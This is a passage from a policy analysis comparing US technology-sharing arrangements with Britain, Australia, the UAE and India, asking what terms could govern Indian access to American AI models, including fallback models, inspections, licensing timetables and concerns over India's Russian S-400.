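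For most Indian users, a sudden switch to a weaker model would do less harm than losing the service. Anthropic already uses an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer individual questions that Fable 5's filter blocks. India and the United States could agree to handle a withdrawal the same way. If Washington ordered a model offline, the developer would have to move Indian users to an older one at once and keep that service running for an agreed period.

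Washington could then remove the dangerous ability quickly without stopping every Indian service built on the model. Indian organizations would still have to test their software on the older model in advance, because software that works with one model can fail with another.

The arrangement would help CERT-In much less. CERT-In wants Mythos because it can find flaws that weaker models miss, but the United States is most likely to withdraw that same ability. For this use, India would need either a firm promise from the United States or a comparable model of its own.

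## How India's terms compare with those of other American partners

Other countries sought firm American promises about sensitive technology before India did. Britain has received American nuclear weapons information under a 1958 agreement. Australia and Britain can import much of America's military technology without a license for each transfer under a rule for AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States. Certain approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) can import advanced AI chips without a license. India's own civil nuclear agreement with the United States has published terms on supply and inspection that go further than any known terms of the defense agreements.

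| Arrangement | What the partner receives | Who checks | After a breach | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK nuclear defense agreement | Weapons information, submarine reactors, nuclear material | Each government checks itself | The governments consult | Both must agree, but either can stop sharing information on a year's notice |
| AUKUS exemption | Most military items and services, for approved users | The governments vet users in advance | Users can lose approval, and American arms-export law applies | The United States can change its rule |
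| US–India civil nuclear agreement | Fuel, reactors and related information for civilian use | International inspectors | Consultation, then possibly the return of supplies | Either side can give a year's notice |
| UAE chip rule | Advanced AI chips, for listed recipients | An American export control officer works with UAE authorities | American export-control law applies | The United States can change its rule |
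| India's defense agreements | Supplies, encrypted equipment, map data, classified information | Mostly India, with limited American checks | The governments probably consult | Either side can probably leave at fairly short notice |

### Britain and the sharing of know-how

The US–UK agreement is the United States' most comprehensive agreement of its kind, according to the Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). The amended text, reproduced in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Agreement for Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense*, bars the transfer of complete nuclear weapons, but each government shares information it judges the other needs to improve its own weapon design and manufacture. British scientists therefore get help making weapons, which is close to what Pranab Mukherjee wanted for India in 2005 when he asked for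 the technology behind American equipment.

Three clauses in the British agreement would help with AI. GSOMIA covers only classified information, but the British agreement also covers unclassified technology subject to export controls. The recipient has to protect that technology at least as well as the provider does. A similar clause in an AI agreement could protect a company's unclassified research methods if the two governments first listed them as controlled.

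The provider can also specify which categories of people may see what it shares. An American developer would much prefer this to the looser contractor rule in the GSOMIA-type agreements with Japan, because it could be used to restrict access to a model's weights to the staff of a single laboratory.

The agreement also sets out who owns new inventions. If British government scientists invent something using American information, Britain normally transfers the American patent rights to the United States and keeps a free license for government use. Britain can still use or license the invention outside the United States, though the US government gets a free license for its own purposes. A similar rule could divide ownership of a model that India trained on American data, but the two governments would still need a separate clause on whether India could export it.

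The British agreement has no inspection clause and no penalties, and the governments settle disagreements by talking. These terms suit two countries that have worked together on nuclear weapons for decades, but they would give American officials little reassurance about a partner whose security practices they knew less well.

The agreement also does not guarantee supply. Between 1963 and 1971, when Britain had stopped testing nuclear weapons, the United States withdrew help on everything except "basic technology matters", according to a memo quoted in Nonpro Archive's *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024). British officials still worried about a cut-off in the 1980s. A 2024 amendment removed the ten-year expiry date for physical transfers, but each government still decides whether a particular transfer is an unreasonable risk. Even terms as generous as Britain's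 would not guarantee India access to American AI.

### AUKUS and approval in advance

Congress created the AUKUS exemption from State Department licensing, and the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025) sets out its final form.

Suppose an Australian company wants American drawings for an aircraft part. It first agrees to compliance terms, and the governments vet it. Once it is on the list of authorized users, a registered American company can send it the drawings without applying for a license. More than 700 Australian and British organizations had joined the list by December 2025. This license exemption also covers classified items if the users meet extra conditions.

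The United States excludes its most sensitive technology, including some missile parts and classified equipment for use against satellites. The State Department compared three months of license requests with the list of exclusions and found that about 18 percent involved excluded items. It still processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days.

The AUKUS approach vets private companies better than India's Industrial Security Annex has so far. American exporters can check the AUKUS list to see which foreign companies qualify, but no comparable list for India appears to be public. The United States and India could keep one list of approved Indian organizations and another of AI models that still need case-by-case decisions. An Indian hospital or bank on the first list could then use most models without waiting for US approval each time.

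The exemption would not cover an ordinary commercial model, because it applies only to military items that the State Department regulates. It also doesn't set a common level of computer security. When a commenter asked for harmonized cybersecurity standards, the department replied that this was outside the scope of the rule. Exporters can use the list to confirm that a company is acceptable, but not that its data center could stop a state hacking agency.

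Australia and Britain also face restrictions. They need American permission to send a fourth country any product they make from American technical data received under the exemption. Encryption equipment still needs the National Security Agency's approval. India's separate treatment of encrypted radios under COMCASA is therefore not, in itself, a sign of unusual distrust.

India would need an act of Congress to join the arrangement, even if the State Department supported the idea. When a commenter asked the department to include Canada, it refused because Congress had written the law only for Australia and Britain. (Canada has an older exemption of its own.)

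### What India accepted for nuclear power

India has already agreed to outside inspection of sensitive American technology, but that agreement covers reactors rather than weapons or software. The civil nuclear agreement, published in the State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007), allows trade in fuel, reactors and related information. It excludes secret weapons data, and the governments would have to amend it before sharing technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel.

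The inspectors come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether countries divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. India's agreement with the agency took effect on May 11, 2009, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Inspectors may check any item the agreement covers, but they must keep inspections to the minimum needed to be effective and may not operate the plant themselves (Chellaney 2008, *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II*).

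India accepted this partly because the inspections apply to civilian plants and not to its military program. It also agreed to some American visits under a 2010 arrangement on reprocessing. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010) reports that teams of up to ten Americans may visit each plant built for the purpose, at times both governments agree on. India therefore objects to inspectors on its military bases but not to all inspection. An AI agreement that put American model weights in a civilian data center, with assessors from several countries, would have a reasonable precedent.

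AI assessors could not copy the IAEA's methods, though. Nuclear inspectors compare the material a plant should have with what it actually has, and a shortage suggests diversion. Counting would not reveal a copied model, so AI assessors would have to examine the site's security, network limits and logs. There is also no established international agency to employ them.

The nuclear agreement deals with India's fear of a cut-off more thoroughly than COMCASA seems to. The United States agreed to support an Indian fuel reserve that could last the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies stopped, the two countries would bring together other suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore them. In return, India agreed to keep its civilian plants under inspection permanently. The closest AI equivalent of the fuel reserve would be a local copy of the weights, the form of access Washington has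 most reason to refuse. Agreements with several developers would be easier to arrange, but if the developers were all American, one order from Washington could still affect them all.

Another useful clause sets a timetable for licenses. If officials can't process an application within two months, they have to explain the delay if asked. After a refusal, or a delay of more than four months, the other government can call for urgent talks, which must take place within 30 days. A similar timetable might have required American officials to explain CERT-In's long wait for access to Mythos, though it would not have guaranteed access.

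The agreement also makes withdrawal slow and potentially expensive. A government that wants to leave must give a year's notice, state its reasons and hold talks first. It can stop cooperating sooner if it decides the talks cannot succeed. Either side can then demand its supplies back, but it must pay their market value and the cost of removing them. Washington wanted the right to reclaim supplies mainly in case India tested another nuclear weapon, according to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India*.

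Compensation would suit AI quite well, since a developer could pay Indian users for the cost of moving to another model. A right of return would be a poor fit because weights are easy to copy. If a model were dangerous, holding the consultations before suspending access would take too long, so they would have to come afterward.

Under an attached note on mixtures of American and Indian material, if a quarter of the fuel in an Indian-built reactor was American, American rights would generally apply to a quarter of the resulting plutonium. Nobody can divide a trained model this way, but India could cite the principle if Washington claimed control over an entire Indian model because a small share of its training data was American.

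The civil nuclear agreement shows that good terms don't always produce quick results. *US, India Expand Defence, Civil Nuclear Cooperation, Says Senior US Official* (Pandey, 2026) reports that American nuclear companies were still exploring opportunities in India almost two decades after the text came out, and only after India had eased its laws on liability for accidents. An AI agreement that left open who would pay for a leak or a harmful failure could face similar delays.

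### The UAE's list of approved chip buyers

The UAE arrangement is the only one of the four that deals directly with AI. It covers the chips that train and run models rather than the models themselves.

American approval came in stages. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed to cooperate on AI, including a planned cluster of data centers in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department approved chips equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors for the Emirati company G42, and the same amount for Humain of Saudi Arabia. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). By March 2026 American officials had acknowledged G42's progress on a "Regulated Technology Environment" and tied further chip supplies to demonstrable compliance with security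 rules (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

A Commerce Department rule then took effect on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that chips can enter the UAE without a license only if the final recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list includes UAE government agencies but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also includes G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Other companies can apply, and the Commerce Secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days.

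Unlike India's defense agreements, the UAE rule comes from the Commerce Department, which licenses civilian technology, and it applies to unclassified products that private companies own. It also covers everyone who uses the chips. If Commerce wrote a similar rule for AI models, it could approve an Indian data center and each organization that used the model weights there.

The security conditions are harder to judge because the July rule does not spell out a detailed security standard. Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own UAE licenses. Chips are easier to monitor than model weights because inspectors can count them.

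The UAE's approval is not permanent either. G42 and Core42 will lose their automatic approval on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies, although they can apply to keep it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't explain how a company would become American. India would be very unlikely to accept such a condition for a company like Tata, since one of India's main reasons for developing its own AI is to depend less on the United States.

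India's terms for chips were better than the UAE's. The Commerce Department placed India in a favorable export group, A:5, in 2018. According to Covington, in July 2026 Commerce was enforcing the chip license requirement mainly for less favored countries and for companies with Chinese parents. Most Indian buyers therefore probably needed no license, while an Emirati company outside the approved list still did.

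### Why India's defense terms are narrower

India gets less than Britain or Australia mainly because it is not an ally. The US–UK agreement applies only while both countries take part in a mutual defense arrangement, and India has always refused to join such an arrangement. Chatham House's *Modi’s Washington visit highlights India’s importance to the US* (2025) describes India as neither an adversary, like China, nor an ally, like Britain or Japan. India is clearly more than an ordinary arms customer, though, since most customers don't have all five agreements.

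This position is partly India's choice. CLAWS, an Indian think tank on land warfare, argued in June 2026 that India opposes military alliances but not military agreements. By that reasoning, the foundational agreements let India work more closely with Washington without giving up its ties to Moscow or its contacts with Beijing. India receives less than an ally would, but it has no duty to fight beside the United States or support its wars.

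A country can also get better terms without an alliance. The United States named India a Major Defense Partner in 2016 and gave the UAE the same status in 2024, though Morgan Lewis points out that the status does not authorize any exports by itself. The July 2026 rule also cites the UAE's help during the American campaign against Iran, its controls on sensitive goods and its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. India stayed on good terms with both sides in that war and has much less money to invest. It could still offer a much larger market and many more engineers than the UAE, but it would probably have to accept detailed conditions for each project.

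### Russian equipment and contact with China

American officials' most concrete reason to be careful with India is India's purchase of the S-400, a Russian air defense system with long-range radar. The United States removed Turkey, a NATO ally, from its F-35 fighter program in 2019 because Turkey had bought the S-400. American officials feared that the system's radar would record how the stealthy F-35 appeared in flight and that the data would reach Russia.

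India has the S-400 too, and is unlikely to give it up. Sameer Lalwani, an American defense analyst, said in the podcast *The Quiet Resilience of U.S.–India Defense Cooperation* (Vaishnav and Lalwani, 2025) that Indians praised the system's performance in the 2025 conflict with Pakistan. CLAWS says that India kept buying Russian arms and energy while it was signing the American agreements.

How much this matters depends on what India uses AI for. A hosted model that checks an Indian power company's software would not need to connect to a Russian radar. The risk is much greater in air defense. Lalwani said the 2025 conflict had exposed problems in combining information from India's different systems, and that AI could help commanders do this faster. To be useful, an American model would probably need data from Russian radars and might have to send results back to Russian equipment. This makes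 air defense, one of India's most valuable military uses of AI, also one of the hardest for Washington to approve.

A one-way connection would reduce the danger by letting radar data reach the model while preventing anything about the model from travelling back to the radar. Indian officers would then have to pass on the results by some other route, which would cause a delay when a missile might be minutes away.

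The United States has already shown some flexibility by sending F-35s to the exercise at Jodhpur in September 2026, even though India operates the S-400. The visit suggests that American officials now treat India's Russian equipment as a risk to manage rather than a reason to refuse all advanced technology. It doesn't prove that Washington would accept a permanent connection, because American planners could choose where the aircraft flew and then take them home.

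India's wider relationship with Russia also causes concern. PBS's *Rubio's visit to India focuses on U.S. trade tensions* reports that India's purchases of discounted Russian oil have at times strained relations with Washington. Lalwani (2026) writes in *As Rubio Lands in India, the U.S.-India Relationship Is Stronger* that India's closeness to Russia and its renewed contact with China have made some people in Washington more skeptical of India. Oil purchases and border talks do not expose American secrets, but long military ties give Russian technicians and officials more contact with Indian forces, and so more chances to learn about the American equipment used alongside Russian equipment.

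A documented leak would be stronger evidence. Lalwani does not list one among his reasons for the renewed skepticism, and the CLAWS article on the agreements doesn't mention one. But neither work is an investigation of Indian security, and both governments would have reasons to keep a breach secret. The 2009 monitoring arrangement also keeps American inspectors away from Indian bases, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence that India has protected everything it received.

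### How far shared interests go

The main reply to these worries is that India has its own strong reasons to keep American technology away from China. Lalwani said in the podcast that China had helped Pakistan with surveillance and targeting during the 2025 conflict. He also described Chinese survey ships off both of India's coasts soon afterward.

He saw the improvement in India–China relations as mostly practical. Keeping troops at 17,000 feet uses a lot of fuel and exhausts the army, so India had good reason to reduce the confrontation on the border. The further withdrawals that some observers expected had not happened by December 2025. The argument is convincing for China but applies much less to Russia, which India does not regard as a threat.

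Lalwani also credits years of frequent joint training, planning and patrols, which have taught each military's officers how the other side operates. India has become a full member of the Combined Maritime Forces, so some of this contact now takes place in standing operations as well as exercises.

That experience is good evidence that Indian and American officers can cooperate, but it is less useful for predicting whether model weights would be safe in India, because a loyal partner can still have a poorly defended data center. The UAE had to show progress on security at a particular company before it received more favorable treatment. American officials would learn more from a similar test at an Indian site than from another joint exercise, and India could use the test to answer doubts about its ties to Russia without breaking with Moscow.

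### Working ties at the end of 2026

The ten-year defense framework of October 31, 2025, covers AI as well as the subjects of the older agreements. The U.S. Department of War fact sheet calls for better secure communications, more exchange of geospatial data and joint work on AI and on teams of humans and machines. The two countries also plan to review export controls and to share information and facilities for testing defense equipment. Shared testing could be a practical first step for AI, since the governments could evaluate a model together before India received wider access. The fact sheet sets no deadlines and does not promise India any particular technology.

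In the podcast, Lalwani emphasized the framework's use of the word "deter", which he said earlier versions had not included. He took China to be the unnamed target. If he is right, the two governments have become more open about their common purpose, but they would still have to agree on who may hold a model's weights.

The Military Cooperation Group held talks on cybersecurity and defense technologies in November 2026 under the 2025 framework, according to India New England News. Air Marshal Tejinder Singh led the Indian side and Lieutenant General George Rowell of the US Indo-Pacific Command the American side. These officers could work out how to protect an AI system during an exercise, but they have no authority over the Commerce Department's licenses.

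The meeting took place while the governments disagreed about tariffs, market access and American action against Indian technology firms over visas. Pandey reports that S. Paul Kapur, a US assistant secretary of state, had nevertheless said in July that the governments were expanding defense and nuclear cooperation and the adoption of "trusted AI".

Lalwani argued in October 2026 that such cooperation had outlasted the political disputes. He pointed to continued work on defense production, space, AI infrastructure and maritime security, and to trade, which grew by almost 12 percent in 2025. He thought the relationship looked worse than it was because its failures are public, while its successes are often technical, secret or slow to appear.

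Others are less optimistic. Basant Sanghera, a former White House official, said relations had stabilized but strategic mistrust remained (Jha's *India-US ties in stabilisation phase, not reset, says ex-White House official* (2026)). Nirupama Rao, a former head of India's foreign service, sees a deeper disagreement about what partnership means. She wrote that Washington often expects political compliance from partners, while India expects to remain free to differ with it over Russia, Iran and China (IANS's *India-US partnership navigates differences over strategic priorities* (2026)).

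The public record mostly supports Lalwani on military cooperation. The framework, the September exercises and the November talks went ahead despite the disputes. His explanation is harder to test, because outsiders can't count successes that governments keep secret. His explanation also applies better to existing arrangements than to new ones. Officers can keep using LEMOA or COMCASA while their leaders argue about tariffs, but finishing a new agreement would probably require a 2+2 meeting of ministers, and those meetings had lapsed by May 2026.
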